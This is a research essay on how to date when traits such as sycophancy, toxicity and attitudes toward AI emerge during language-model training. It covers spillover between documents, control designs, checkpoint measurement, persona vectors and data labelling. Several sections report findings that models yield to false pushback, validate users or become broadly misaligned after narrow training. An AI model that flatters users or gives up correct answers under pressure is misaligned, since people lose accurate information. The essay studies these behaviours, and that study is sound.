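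Averaging enough tiny effects makes them visible in these results because every inserted document is paired with one held out of training. A trait score has no held-out counterpart, so the results are less encouraging for diffuse traits than they might seem.

### Early text fades while new text arrives

Banaei and colleagues also scored the documents at 24 checkpoints during the stage. Before insertion, the difference between partners was within 0.0011 nats per token of zero, as expected. After insertion, it jumped and then faded.

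| When the document went in | Peak effect (nats per token) | Share of the peak left at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | at most 21% |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | at most 82% |

The shares are upper limits because the first checkpoint after an insertion came 495 updates late on average and so missed the true peak. Multiplying the two columns gives about 0.018 in both rows, so it hardly matters at the final checkpoint when a document went in, even though most of the early documents' effect is gone. This near-perfect cancellation depends on how the learning rate falls during the stage, and Banaei and colleagues warn against expecting it elsewhere. The Pythia runs didn't show it. The effect that remains at the end of midtraining is fairly durable, since 89 percent of the average effect was still there after the full official post-training.

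Nobody has measured whether contributions to a trait fade in the same way. If they do, changes between checkpoints could be misleading. For example, if each window adds 1 point to a toxicity score and 10 percent of the accumulated score fades during each window, the score rises toward 10 and levels off as new contributions replace what fades. A researcher comparing neighboring checkpoints would then see no change and might wrongly conclude that the recent windows had no effect. A control model trained without the latest window's toxic text would score a point lower, but a single series of checkpoints doesn't include that comparison.

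### Spillover is most of what a trait is

Spillover is the effect of training on one document on the model's behavior toward other documents or prompts. Banaei and colleagues could measure it because the held-out documents were in neither model's training data. The gains on these documents were not near zero, as they would have been if training on a document affected only that document. The gains below are in nats per token, and the last column covers documents inserted once.

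| Source | Tokens inserted | Gain of held-out documents | Additional gain from a document's own insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 60.8 million | 0.0421 | 0.0232 |
| Wikipedia (pages new to the model) | 1.6 million | 0.0107 | 0.018 |
| StackExchange | 0.8 million | 0.0066 | 0.0251 |

An arXiv paper that was never in the training data gained 0.0421, while an inserted paper gained about 0.065. Nearly two thirds of the inserted paper's gain therefore came from training on other documents, which had made the model better at predicting arXiv papers in general.

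Some of this shift may come from the rerun's setup, which used fewer graphics processors than the official run and a different implementation of one of the model's operations. Banaei and colleagues can't completely separate the effects of these differences from those of the data. But they point out that the largest shift was in the source that received 90 percent of the inserted tokens. Ordinary run-to-run variation also seems too small to explain the shift, since two official runs with different data orders differed by only 0.0001 on average on held-out text.

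The effect of exact copies grew roughly in proportion to their number. A paper inserted 32 times had an effect of 0.7258, about 31 times the effect of a single copy. The experiment doesn't clearly show how spillover grows with the amount of text that is merely similar. Edited Wikipedia pages received more tokens than the new pages but shifted less, possibly because the model had already trained on the originals.

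In document-level work, spillover is a nuisance. If the held-out documents come from a different source than the trained ones, the difference in spillover looks like an effect of training on those documents. Banaei and colleagues tested this with groups of 13 arXiv papers that were not in the training data, using StackExchange posts as the comparison. In more than 99.9 percent of trials, the test falsely indicated that the model had trained on the papers, and larger groups would not have helped.

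In an appendix, Lesci and colleagues state a version of the no-spillover assumption for the older approach of training many models with and without an example: training on one text has a negligible effect on any held-out text. This is reasonable for a single text, but a window contains a million of them. In their own estimator, spillover cancels out when trained and held-out texts are compared, because shuffling exposes both to it about equally.

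For a trait, that subtraction would remove the effect of interest. Ideally, a toxicity test's prompts never appeared in the training data, so training can change the model's answers only through spillover from other text. A model has more of a trait the more it generalizes from its training text.

Economists have the same problem when a policy affects the neighbors of the places it targets. Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, shows that when trends are otherwise parallel,

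difference-in-differences = total effect − average spillover onto the controls.

For the arXiv papers, the difference is 0.0653 − 0.0421 = 0.0232. A researcher measuring the effect of one paper's own insertion should choose controls that receive as much spillover as the trained papers, but measuring the total effect requires controls that receive none. A trait study needs the total effect, so good controls for document-level work are the least suitable ones for it.

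The choice of controls can change a study's conclusion. Butts gives the example of Empowerment Zones, a US program that offered businesses incentives to move to poor neighborhoods. Neumark and Kolko (2010) compared the zones with areas within 1,000 feet and found no significant effect. Busso and colleagues (2013) compared them with areas that had applied and been rejected, which were typically far away, and found a significant drop in poverty. Both results make sense if the nearby areas also benefited from the program.

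Random assignment doesn't solve this problem. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) discusses data in which a treatment also affected the siblings of the people who received it. The simple difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people was close to zero, because the treatment had affected the untreated group too.

### Using one facet of a trait as a control for another

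Butts recommends choosing controls that are too far from the treatment for spillover to reach them. Prompts aren't separated by miles as neighborhoods are, so a researcher would have to decide which prompts are far from a given text. The most promising way is to divide the trait into facets. No published study appears to have tried this with exposure timing, so the rest of this argument relies on inference from related results.

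Suppose that a midtraining mix contains a lot of fiction about military AI. A researcher could measure the model's attitude toward AI with two sets of prompts, one about military uses and one about medicine, and treat the medical prompts as controls. Let A be the share of hostile answers to the military prompts and B the share for the medical ones. Then

estimated effect = [ A(c) − A(g−1) ] − [ B(c) − B(g−1) ].

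Anything that changes both shares equally, such as a general shift in how the model answers questions, cancels out. This design is established in public health. Lopez Bernal and colleagues list "control outcomes" among six common types of control.

The design requires the model to train on an unusually large amount of text about military AI at a known time. That rarely happens in shuffled pretraining, but it can happen in midtraining or when researchers insert the text. The two shares must also be ones that would change in parallel without that text. The hardest requirement to meet is that training on military fiction does not change the medical answers.

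Suppose the fiction raises A by d points and B by λd, where λ measures how far the effect generalizes. The estimate is then (1 − λ)d. In the table, d is 6 points, and the effect on the whole trait is the average over the two sets of prompts.

| Generalization (λ) | Rise in A | Rise in B | Estimated effect | Actual effect on the whole trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
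| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

As the effect generalizes further, the change in the trait doubles while the estimate falls to zero. So an estimate of zero could mean that the text had no effect or that it changed the model's whole attitude toward AI. A clearly positive estimate is more useful because it is a lower bound on the effect on A, as long as λ is between 0 and 1.

The bias can also go the other way. Lopez Bernal and colleagues note that when a program discourages doctors from prescribing one drug, they may switch to a similar one. Using the similar drug as the control would then exaggerate the program's effect. The same problem would arise if a model learned to flatter users less but agree with them more, and agreement were used as the control. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise excluding any control that the intervention could affect indirectly, which is sensible but might leave no facets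 to use as controls.

Sycophancy offers the strongest evidence that usable facets can be found. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. They defined a direction for each behavior as the average difference in activations between examples with and without it. The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to the other two in every layer. The two kinds of agreement had almost the same direction in the early layers, but their directions had separated by the middle of the model. Adding one of these directions to the activations changed the matching behavior strongly and the others very little.

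Praise might therefore work as a control for false agreement. But the experiment changed the activations of finished models and didn't train them. Two behaviors can be separate inside a model and still increase together during training, for instance because people who flatter others in writing also tend to agree with them.

Emergent misalignment is close to the worst case for finding an untreated comparison group. Training on bad career advice also caused misalignment on questions about unrelated subjects. Those questions would have seemed like ideal controls, but using them would have subtracted much of the effect.

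A researcher can test which case applies. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) developed a test for a similar problem. They wanted to run ten experiments in one training run, which is valid only if no experiment affects the outcome of another. For each experiment, they continued training OLMo 2 1B from an intermediate checkpoint for a few steps, replacing about 1 percent of the data with text from that experiment, and measured the outcomes of all ten. They found no significant effects of one experiment on the outcome of another.

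When Bordt and Pawelczyk applied the test to standard benchmarks, they got different results. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. Facets of a trait are probably more like these two benchmarks than like the ten experiments, which covered subjects as different as fictional facts, random strings and hidden triggers. Bordt and Pawelczyk urge caution when two experiments target similar behaviors.

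The same test would work for facets. Training briefly on military fiction and measuring the medical answers gives an estimate of λ, and dividing the original estimate by 1 − λ corrects the bias. However, at λ = 0.9 this division multiplies any measurement error by ten. A λ measured at one checkpoint also may not hold at another. The correction is therefore practical only for facets that are already fairly separate.

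Combining several facets into one control doesn't avoid the problem either. In a synthetic control, researchers weight several untreated series so that they match the treated one before the intervention. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) warns that the weights can favor the series that spillover affects most. This seems likely for a trait, since the facets that moved most like A in the past probably did so because the same kinds of text affect them. Dropping those facets would reduce the contamination but make the control less comparable to A.

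Another option is to add a third comparison, for example by measuring both facets in a second language. According to *Three's a crowd* (2026), such triple-difference designs are also biased when spillover reaches the comparison groups. The paper's correction requires some controls on the treated side that spillover doesn't reach, and it fails if spillover crosses both dimensions of the comparison. A model that generalizes from one facet to another may well generalize across languages too.

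The facet design is therefore most reliable when the "trait" is several separate habits with a common name. For a general disposition, the comparison has to be another model. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes how to make one by going back to a saved checkpoint, changing the batches that follow and repeating that part of the training. Banaei and colleagues plan to release their checkpoints, so anyone could compare the toxicity of their final model with that of the official one. A small dose of arXiv papers is unlikely to make much difference. The Allen Institute also released runs of the same stage with two other data orders, and comparing them would give a first idea of how much a toxicity score varies when the content stays the same.

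## Measuring the trait at each checkpoint

Any method for timing a trait needs a score that means the same thing at every checkpoint. This is hard because researchers write most trait tests for chat assistants, while nearly all the checkpoints in a training run are saved before the model becomes one. If a test works better on late checkpoints than on early ones, the score will change even if the trait stays the same.

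### Testing a model that only continues text

Before post-training, a model only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, as in an exam. Researchers therefore rewrite the test as the start of a document whose continuation will show the trait.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) measured four traits during pretraining: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor. A chat test would instruct the assistant to be sycophantic and then ask it a question. They replaced the instruction with a description of a man called Alex, and the question with the start of a sentence about him, such as "If Alex was asked to explain how a computer works". The model continued the sentence for up to 64 tokens. They also used prompts without the description to measure how the model portrays Alex when nothing in the prompt suggests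 a trait. The same approach should work for attitudes toward AI, for instance with unfinished sentences about a hospital's new AI system.

The results depend on the kind of document. For the evil trait, the researchers also tried dialogues and short stories. Character descriptions produced usable examples 72 percent of the time, stories 28 percent and dialogues 14 percent. A researcher who used only dialogues could easily conclude that the trait appeared later in training.

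Small changes in wording also affect the measurement, even for chat models. The SFT model's sycophancy rate ranged from 0 to 65 percent across the 11 objections that Blank and colleagues used. After DPO, the rate for one objection had risen by 49 points and the rate for another was still zero, so a study that used only one wording could have found a large effect or none.

The questions should stay the same from one checkpoint to the next. If each checkpoint had its own list, the later lists would include harder questions, and a rising rate of giving in could simply mean that the model was less sure of its answers. Blank and colleagues kept only questions that all 49 of their models answered correctly at first. Just 1,032 of 14,042 qualified, and those were mostly easy, which probably lowers the rate. The SFT model gave in 12.5 percent of the time on these questions and 22.6 percent of the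 time on 500 others that only it had to get right, though the wordings may also have differed. Early checkpoints can't answer many of these questions, so a series that starts early needs much simpler facts.

The decoding settings, which control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities, should also stay fixed. Blank and colleagues always took the most likely token. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sampled ten continuations for each prompt, which takes more computing but shows how much the responses vary.

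### Incoherent answers and unreliable judges

Base models often produce rambling or broken text, and a judge will usually find no trait in it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues therefore scored base models only on coherent responses. On ELEPHANT, one of their benchmarks, they kept 15 to 36 percent of the OLMo 3 base model's responses, depending on the dataset. The filter raised the base score from 36.9 to 52.9, so the apparent rise from base to SFT shrank from 47 points to 31.

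Filtering out incoherent responses keeps broken text from being wrongly scored as "not sycophantic". But it also changes which prompts count, and the prompts that a weak model can handle may not be typical. A safer comparison would use only the prompts that both checkpoints answered coherently, and would report the share of responses that passed the filter.

A model can also seem to have a trait because it nearly always gives the same answer. In one test, models were given posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be wrong. The OLMo 3 base model sided with the writer 99.7 percent of the time, which looks like extreme sycophancy, while the SmolLM3 base model did so 0.2 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues concluded that both models were favoring one label regardless of the post. Including posts where the writer was right exposes this problem.

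The trait is usually scored by another language model, whose judgments need to be checked against people's. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues, human raters agreed with the judge 91 percent of the time, but each comparison paired a response the judge had scored below 20 out of 100 with one it had scored above 70. This shows that the judge can separate clear cases, but it is little evidence of whether the judge can detect an average change of two points between checkpoints. The choice of judge can also shift the whole scale. For the evil trait in dialogues, one judge gave steered responses an average of about 20 and another about 48, even though the two judges led to nearly the same direction in the model's activations. Switching judges partway through a series of checkpoints would look like a sudden change in the model.

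### Sampling error and checkpoint variation

Even with a perfect judge, two kinds of error remain. Sampling error comes from using a limited number of prompts and responses. With 1,000 independent responses and a true rate of 30 percent, the measured rate will typically be off by about 1.4 points. Checkpoint variation is a real but temporary difference between models. The last few batches before a save shift the model slightly, so its score may change a little without any lasting change in the trait.

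More prompts reduce only the sampling error. To estimate the other kind, a researcher can look at the changes between neighboring checkpoints in a stretch with no clear trend. If each checkpoint varies independently with standard deviation τ, then

variance of the changes = 2τ² + s²,

where s is the sampling error of one change. The researcher can estimate s by repeatedly redrawing the questions at random and recomputing the change. It is important to redraw whole questions, because a model that gives in to one objection will probably give in to other objections about the same question.

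Suppose the changes have a standard deviation of 4 points and s is 2 points. Then τ² = (16 − 4)/2 = 6, and τ is about 2.4 points. Even with an unlimited number of prompts, the changes would still have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. A rise of 3 points in one window would therefore mean very little, even if its sampling error were small.

### Three benchmarks give different timings

Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B, using three benchmarks that define it differently. The models' developers publish a checkpoint from each stage of training, but Tülu 3 starts from a Llama model whose pretraining data is not public.

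SycEval asks 500 math and 500 medical questions and challenges the model's answers. Half of the challenges come after the model's answer, and half come before the question. Every challenge to a correct answer proposes a wrong one, and the stronger versions add a claim of expertise, a false explanation or an invented research paper. The score is the share of challenges in which the model changes from a correct answer to a wrong one. In the Perez benchmark, users describe themselves and their opinions and then ask what the model thinks. The score is the share of answers that side with the user, so 50 percent is neutral. ELEPHANT covers advice about personal problems. Its summary score averages four rates, including how often the model validates the user's feelings and how often it accepts a doubtful premise.

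The table gives the OLMo 3 scores in percent, along with two sets of results from Blank and colleagues, who didn't test a base model. The final model has also gone through reinforcement learning.

| Test | Base | SFT | DPO | Final | Stage with the largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 | Reinforcement learning (+4.1) |
| Perez | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 | Reinforcement learning (+11.7) |
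| ELEPHANT | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 | SFT (+31.0) |
| Blank, no alternative answer named | – | 12.5 | 31.6 | 33.0 | DPO (+19.1) |
| Blank, wrong answer named | – | 97.5 | 96.7 | 94.5 | None |

From base to SFT, OLMo 3 became much less sycophantic on SycEval but much more sycophantic on ELEPHANT. Both results can be correct, because yielding to a false claim and validating someone's feelings are different behaviors. A researcher who ran only one of these tests would conclude that sycophancy had fallen or risen depending on which test they chose.

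The SycEval drop comes entirely from the math questions, where the rate fell from 76.8 to 46.9 percent, while the medical rate rose slightly from 84.1 to 86.7. The base model's prompt may explain part of the drop. After the objection, it ends with the label "Revised Answer:", and in ordinary writing the text after such a label usually differs from the original answer. The chat versions have no such label. The base model also gave up wrong math answers for correct ones 72.2 percent of the time, about as often as it did the reverse, so it may have been copying whichever answer the prompt mentioned last.

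SycEval counts only challenges that started from a correct answer, so the mix of questions it scores changes between checkpoints. The published rates imply that medical questions made up about 22 percent of the base model's challenges and 34 percent of the SFT model's. With the base model's mix, the SFT score would have been about 56 instead of 60.5.

The spacing of the checkpoints matters as well. SmolLM3's SycEval score fell from 65.9 in the base model to 53.4 after SFT, which makes SFT look helpful. But a checkpoint between them, after midtraining, scored 24.5, so SFT itself more than doubled the rate. (That checkpoint writes out its reasoning in its answers, which makes it harder to compare with the others.)

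Across the nine combinations of model and benchmark, the SFT models were on average about as sycophantic as the final ones. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points. The ratios behind these averages can mislead because they depend on the baseline. OLMo 3's SFT model had 85 percent of the final model's Perez score, but only 68 percent of its excess over the neutral score of 50. Each stage has only one checkpoint, so the error bars cover sampling error but not variation between checkpoints. OLMo 3's 3.3-point SycEval rise at DPO is just outside the error bars and could easily be checkpoint variation.

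### Whether preference training causes sycophancy

Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, whereas Blank and colleagues found that OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at DPO. However, both studies found that giving in to pushback became more common at DPO in OLMo 3 and less common in Tülu 3. For Tülu 3, the rate fell from 11.4 to 7.0 percent in Blank's test and from 50.9 to 45.1 percent in SycEval. The results differ on how large the OLMo 3 increase was and how much sycophancy came before it.

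Much of the difference in size probably comes from the wording of the pushback. Blank's main wordings state or imply that the answer is wrong without offering another one. When Blank and colleagues instead named a wrong option, as SycEval does, the SFT model already gave in 97.5 percent of the time across six wordings, so DPO could hardly raise the rate. SycEval has a milder version of this problem. At the DPO checkpoint, its medical rate fell from 86.7 percent to 82.2, while its math rate, which had more room to rise, went from 46.9 to 53.5.

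The questions also differ, since SycEval uses math and medical problems with free-form answers, while Blank's test uses easy multiple-choice questions and limits the model's reply to a single letter. Blank's test starts with the SFT model, so it can't show whether DPO created a new habit or revived an old one.

Yang and colleagues report the scores after each stage, whereas Blank and colleagues changed the training itself. Their label reversal is strong evidence that DPO can control how OLMo 3 responds to unspecific pushback, but it doesn't explain why the SFT model almost always accepts a wrong answer that the user names.

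One set of tests could settle most of the disagreement. A researcher would ask the base, midtrained, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints the same questions in the same plain-text format, using both kinds of pushback. The researcher should also test the chat models in their usual format to measure how much the format matters. A neutral request to repeat the answer would serve as a control, since a model may change its answer even without pressure.

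If the base model gave in to unspecific pushback about 30 percent of the time, SFT would have suppressed an existing behavior and DPO would have brought it back. If the base model gave in closer to 10 percent of the time, DPO would have added most of the behavior. Finding out which stage's data is responsible would still require retraining the model with one stage's data changed at a time.

### Scoring the training data against a sycophancy direction

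Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. Like Vennemeyer and colleagues, they computed a sycophancy direction from activations. They used the final model and 450 Perez items, each completed once with the answer that agrees with the user and once with the answer that disagrees. They then ran samples from each training dataset through the model and measured how far the average activations lay along that direction, relative to the average over all the sampled data.

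For OLMo 3, the mean projection was −0.077 for pretraining data, −0.021 for midtraining data, 0.052 for SFT data and 0.066 for preference data. SFT and preference data had equal means for SmolLM3, and SFT data had the higher mean for Tülu 3. For each model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from SFT. SFT also used many more examples than preference training (17 times as many for OLMo 3), so the researchers conclude that the models were probably most exposed to sycophancy during SFT. They add that the projections are "not in and of themselves causally definitive".

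The researchers note that high-scoring text often contains named people and cheerful words, so the direction may partly track a warm, personal tone. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset, for example, consists of math word problems about invented people. In a typical problem, a farmer named Mr. Johnson weighs his cows to check a news report. Subtracting the direction from OLMo 3's activations lowered the sycophancy of open-ended answers by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but adding it raised the score by only 0.8 points, well within the error.

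Another weakness of comparing volumes is that it assumes an SFT example and a preference example have similar effects. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, the effect on the model changed direction even though the amount of exposure stayed the same. Yang and colleagues also compared the chosen and rejected responses in each pair, and the chosen ones scored higher on average in all three model families. That difference is more relevant to DPO than the total volume is.

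### Usable directions early in pretraining

A direction extracted from a base model can show whether the model represents a trait before the trait appears in ordinary answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this on 17 OLMo 3 checkpoints between 4.2 billion and 6.1 trillion tokens. At each one, they had the model continue sentences about an Alex with the trait and an Alex with the opposite trait, and kept only coherent continuations that showed the intended behavior. The average activation over the first group minus the average over the second is the persona vector, v. To test it, they added it to the activations h at one layer while the model wrote:

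h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖.

Here μ is the typical size of the activations at that layer, and c sets the strength of the push. Scaling by μ matters because activations change in size during training, so a push of fixed size would be stronger at some checkpoints than at others.

The first usable vectors appeared at about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22 percent of training. They changed the trait scores 3 to 10 times as much as random directions of the same size or vectors computed after shuffling the labels, which had little effect. The evil vector reached nearly its full effect almost immediately, while humor was barely steerable even at the end of pretraining.

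The vectors kept changing after they appeared. Their cosine similarity with the final vector (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) started at about 0.3 and rose throughout pretraining, fastest at the beginning. Even so, vectors from very early checkpoints could steer the fully post-trained model, although later ones generally worked better. The researchers argue that post-training builds on directions from pretraining instead of replacing them. The evidence supports this fairly well, but steering only shows the effect of strengthening a direction, not how much the model relies on it without intervention.

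The results broadly held for a second model, Apertus 8B. Its first public checkpoint comes 1.4 percent of the way through training, so the results can't show whether its vectors formed equally early.

### Three dates for one trait

"When did the model become sycophantic?" can refer to three different dates, and each needs its own test.

| Date | Test | Sycophancy in OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The model can represent the trait | Steering with a vector from that checkpoint increases the trait | By 21 billion tokens, possibly earlier |
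| A prompt can elicit the trait | The model writes sycophantic text about a character described as sycophantic | At least sometimes by 21 billion tokens, and more reliably later |
| The trait is the default | Ordinary prompts produce it above a fixed rate | Depends on the benchmark |

The first two dates are hard to separate. Extracting a vector requires coherent examples of the trait, so the method can't find a representation before a prompt can elicit at least some of the behavior, though the representation may exist earlier. After that point the two measures differ, since vectors from checkpoints that rarely produced the trait when prompted could steer as strongly as vectors from checkpoints that often did.

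Elicitation also depends on the instruction. When Blank and colleagues told the SFT model to be extremely sycophantic, the rate at which it changed its answers rose by only 0.8 points. Telling it to yield to social pressure raised that rate by 16 points.

A trait's default rate and its steerability can move in opposite directions. In OLMo 3, steering toward sycophancy became less effective at DPO, the same stage where the default rate Blank measured more than doubled. This may be because the two tests define sycophancy differently, or because the steering score subtracts the unsteered level and so has less room to rise when the model is already sycophantic.

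Dating a trait also requires a threshold. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple skills through the training of models including Pythia and OLMo. When each skill was dated by the first checkpoint above a fixed accuracy, the order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, but it was not consistent when the threshold was a share of each model's own best score. This suggests using fixed thresholds for traits too, though traits may behave differently from skills.

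Dating a trait by the first checkpoint above a threshold is risky when scores are noisy, as they were in many of Liu and colleagues' curves. If the true score stays two standard errors below the threshold, each checkpoint has about a 2 percent chance of crossing it by luck. Over 30 checkpoints with independent errors, the chance of at least one false crossing is about 50 percent. Requiring several consecutive checkpoints above the threshold avoids most of these false dates.

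The representations form early in training, which seriously limits what exposure timing can show. OLMo 3's developers saved a checkpoint about every 4 billion tokens, but the ones at 4.2 and 8.4 billion didn't yield usable vectors, so there is no measurement from before the representations formed. Later training windows can show only adjustments, such as a refined direction or a change in the default. Those adjustments can still be large, and the default is often what matters to users.

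Nobody appears to have run the same test on Pythia. If its representations also formed 0.22 percent of the way through training, that would be around step 315, before the first regular checkpoint at step 1,000. If they needed 13 billion tokens, it would be around step 6,200. A researcher should find out which estimate is closer before looking for the cause in any particular training window.

Because the training text was shuffled, the first 0.22 percent resembles the text that follows, and a different early sample would probably have produced much the same representation. The early date therefore shows how little text the model needed to form the representation, but it can't be used to identify the documents responsible.

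## Grouping training documents by topic or tone

A category of documents might account for a trait even if no single document does. A researcher can choose a category, such as text about AI, label every document in the training stream as inside or outside it, and treat the category as the exposure. The researcher can then calculate the category's share of each training window and check whether the trait changed more in windows where that share was higher.

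The labels have to come from software, because a full Pythia run contains 146 million sequences. Labelling software makes mistakes, and when a category is rare, even a low error rate can hide most of that category's effect.

### Four kinds of labeller

A list of keywords needs less compute than any other labeller. C4, a widely used web corpus, excludes every page that contained a word from a public list of obscenities. Such lists ignore context. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) found many uses of "bitch" in a set of historical newspapers, all referring to dogs or other animals. Lists can also flag a lot of text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed text about AI with a blocklist that flagged 9.30 percent of their pretraining data, because they cared more about catching all such text than about keeping harmless pages.

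A toxicity classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. *Dolma* (2024), which documents a training corpus for the OLMo models, describes two classifiers trained on online forum comments, one for hateful text and one for obscene text. Both use fastText, a fast tool that classifies text by its words and short phrases. Perspective, an online service, also scores toxicity, but its rate limits are too low for scoring billions of documents. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) therefore uses a classifier trained on 320,000 comments to imitate Perspective.

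These classifiers can fail on unfamiliar text. When Arnett and colleagues tried one on old books and newspapers, it gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters and too much weight to words such as "fear" and "army". They then trained a classifier for historical text, called Celadon. Its results show why accuracy is misleading for rare categories. Celadon correctly scored 98.5 percent of test passages for discrimination against disabled people. But about 98 percent of its training passages had the lowest score for this, so a program that always gave the lowest score would have done almost as well. On a measure that accounts for how rare the higher scores are, Celadon got 69.7 percent.

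Topic and format classifiers sort all documents, not just the bad ones. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) built WebOrganizer, which gives each web page one of 24 topics, such as Health or Politics, and one of 24 formats, such as News Article or Tutorial. They had a very large model, Llama 3.1 405B, label 80,000 pages, then trained small classifiers to imitate it. The classifiers agreed with the large model on 93.5 percent of topic labels and 91.8 percent of format labels. Agreement fell to 87.1 percent for the hardest topic and 80.5 percent for the hardest format.

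Those figures cover only pages where the large model was at least 75 percent confident, so accuracy on all pages is probably lower. The classifiers also do slightly better when given a page's web address, which the Pile doesn't include. Without the address, agreement was 92.1 percent for topics and 88.9 percent for formats.

The fourth kind of labeller, a language model that reads each document and follows written instructions, is the most flexible and usually the slowest. The table shows estimates of how long four labellers would take to label a full Pythia run, based on speeds from Arnett and colleagues and from Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a corpus of 23.6 billion labelled web documents. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. The two sources used different processors and different texts, so only large differences between the estimates are meaningful.

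| Labeller | What it labels | Documents per GPU-hour | GPU-hours for a full Pythia run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celadon (small classifier) | Toxicity | 1,200,000 | 120 |
| Llama 3.1 (language model) | Toxicity | 29,000 | 5,000 |
| Essential-Web's small model | Topic, format and quality | 253,000 | 580 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (language model) | Topic, format and quality | 5,000 | 29,000 |

The small model in Essential-Web was trained to imitate Qwen2.5-32B and is nearly as reliable. Essential-Web measures reliability with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with two reference models and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The small model averaged 0.71 and Qwen2.5-32B averaged 0.74. Both did worse on narrower subjects. For the small model, kappa was 0.88 for broad topics like science, 0.81 for subjects like mathematics, and 0.63 for subfields like algebra.

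A subject label can find nearly all relevant pages and still be very selective. The small model's label found 97.6 percent of pages from websites that people had confirmed to be about mathematics, while flagging only 0.52 percent of the whole corpus. A simple fastText classifier found a similar share only with a threshold loose enough to flag 47.9 percent of the corpus.

### Finding text for three traits

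Attitudes toward AI concern a subject that can be searched for, but none of WebOrganizer's 24 topics is AI. By its definitions, a review of a robot film would probably count as Entertainment, an article about AI investments as Finance & Business, and a paper on neural networks as Science & Technology. A researcher would need a custom labeller. One sensible design would use a keyword list to find candidates and a language model to discard the ones that aren't about AI. If the list flagged 9 percent of a Pythia run, the language model would have to read 13 million sequences, which would take about 450 GPU-hours at Llama 3.1's speed in the table.

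A toxic tone can occur in text on any subject. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) exposed OLMo 1B to toxic text at a known point in its training. They repeated the last 4 billion tokens of training, replacing about 5 percent of the text with Reddit documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. The original run, which didn't contain these documents, served as the control.

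They scored each sentence of the Reddit text from 0 to 1 with Dolma's classifier. Although every document had failed the filter, 46 percent of the tokens were in sentences that scored below 0.0001, and only 16 percent were in sentences above 0.99. This fits Coalson and colleagues' earlier evidence that toxicity is concentrated in short passages. Labeling whole documents would count a lot of harmless text as exposure to toxicity.

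The model that trained on all of the Reddit text wrote significantly more toxic continuations than every other model in the experiment, including one that trained on only the non-toxic Reddit sentences. Toxic text often comes from forums, so an apparent effect of toxicity could really be an effect of forum style. Forum style alone can't explain the increase here, because both models saw Reddit text. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the second model saw less than half as much of it. Perspective, which scored the continuations, and Dolma's classifier were also both trained on forum comments, so they may miss the same kinds of toxic text.

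Sycophancy isn't tied to a particular topic or tone. People give in to others while discussing any subject, and agreement with a false claim can have the same wording as agreement with a true one. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training data in which a professor states a belief and asks the assistant what it believes. The reply counts as sycophantic only if it agrees with something false. Honest agreements make up 29 percent of the non-sycophantic examples, so a probe that detects only agreement misclassifies them. A labeller for web text would also need to know whether each claim is true, and many claims on the web are opinions.

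A labeller could instead look for people changing their position. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) defines sycophancy as a shift between turns of a conversation, for example when an assistant corrects a false claim and later accepts it. GPT-5's labels for such conversations matched a human's in 88 of 100 cases. That is good enough for the paper's datasets, where half of the examples are sycophantic, but not for the web, where such conversations are presumably rare. If one document in a thousand contained a sycophantic conversation and the labeller misjudged 12 percent of documents with and without one, fewer than one in a hundred flagged documents would contain one.

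Even a perfect labeller might find no sycophancy to label, since the preference data that Blank and colleagues studied raised sycophancy without openly showing it. The sycophancy direction in *Don't Blame The Preferences* can score any text without a topic label. But it comes from questions that include a user's opinion, so it's unclear what a high score means for a web page without a user. A researcher could also pick a format, such as customer support pages, and hope that it teaches models to please people.

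### Why a category is only a hypothesis

Choosing text about AI is a guess about what causes sycophancy, though a more plausible one than choosing customer support pages would be. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that a readable label is only a hypothesis about the cause, because a text's source, structure or vocabulary could produce the same result.

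This is a particular problem when developers switch to a new data mix. Wettig and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu, a popular filter that keeps pages with high educational value, raised the share of Science & Technology pages from 4.1 to 15.8 percent and cut Entertainment from 8.1 to 1.6 percent. If a midtraining mix relied on such a filter, text about AI would probably become more common along with text about physics and statistics, while celebrity news became rarer. A change in the model's attitude toward AI could come from any of these shifts.

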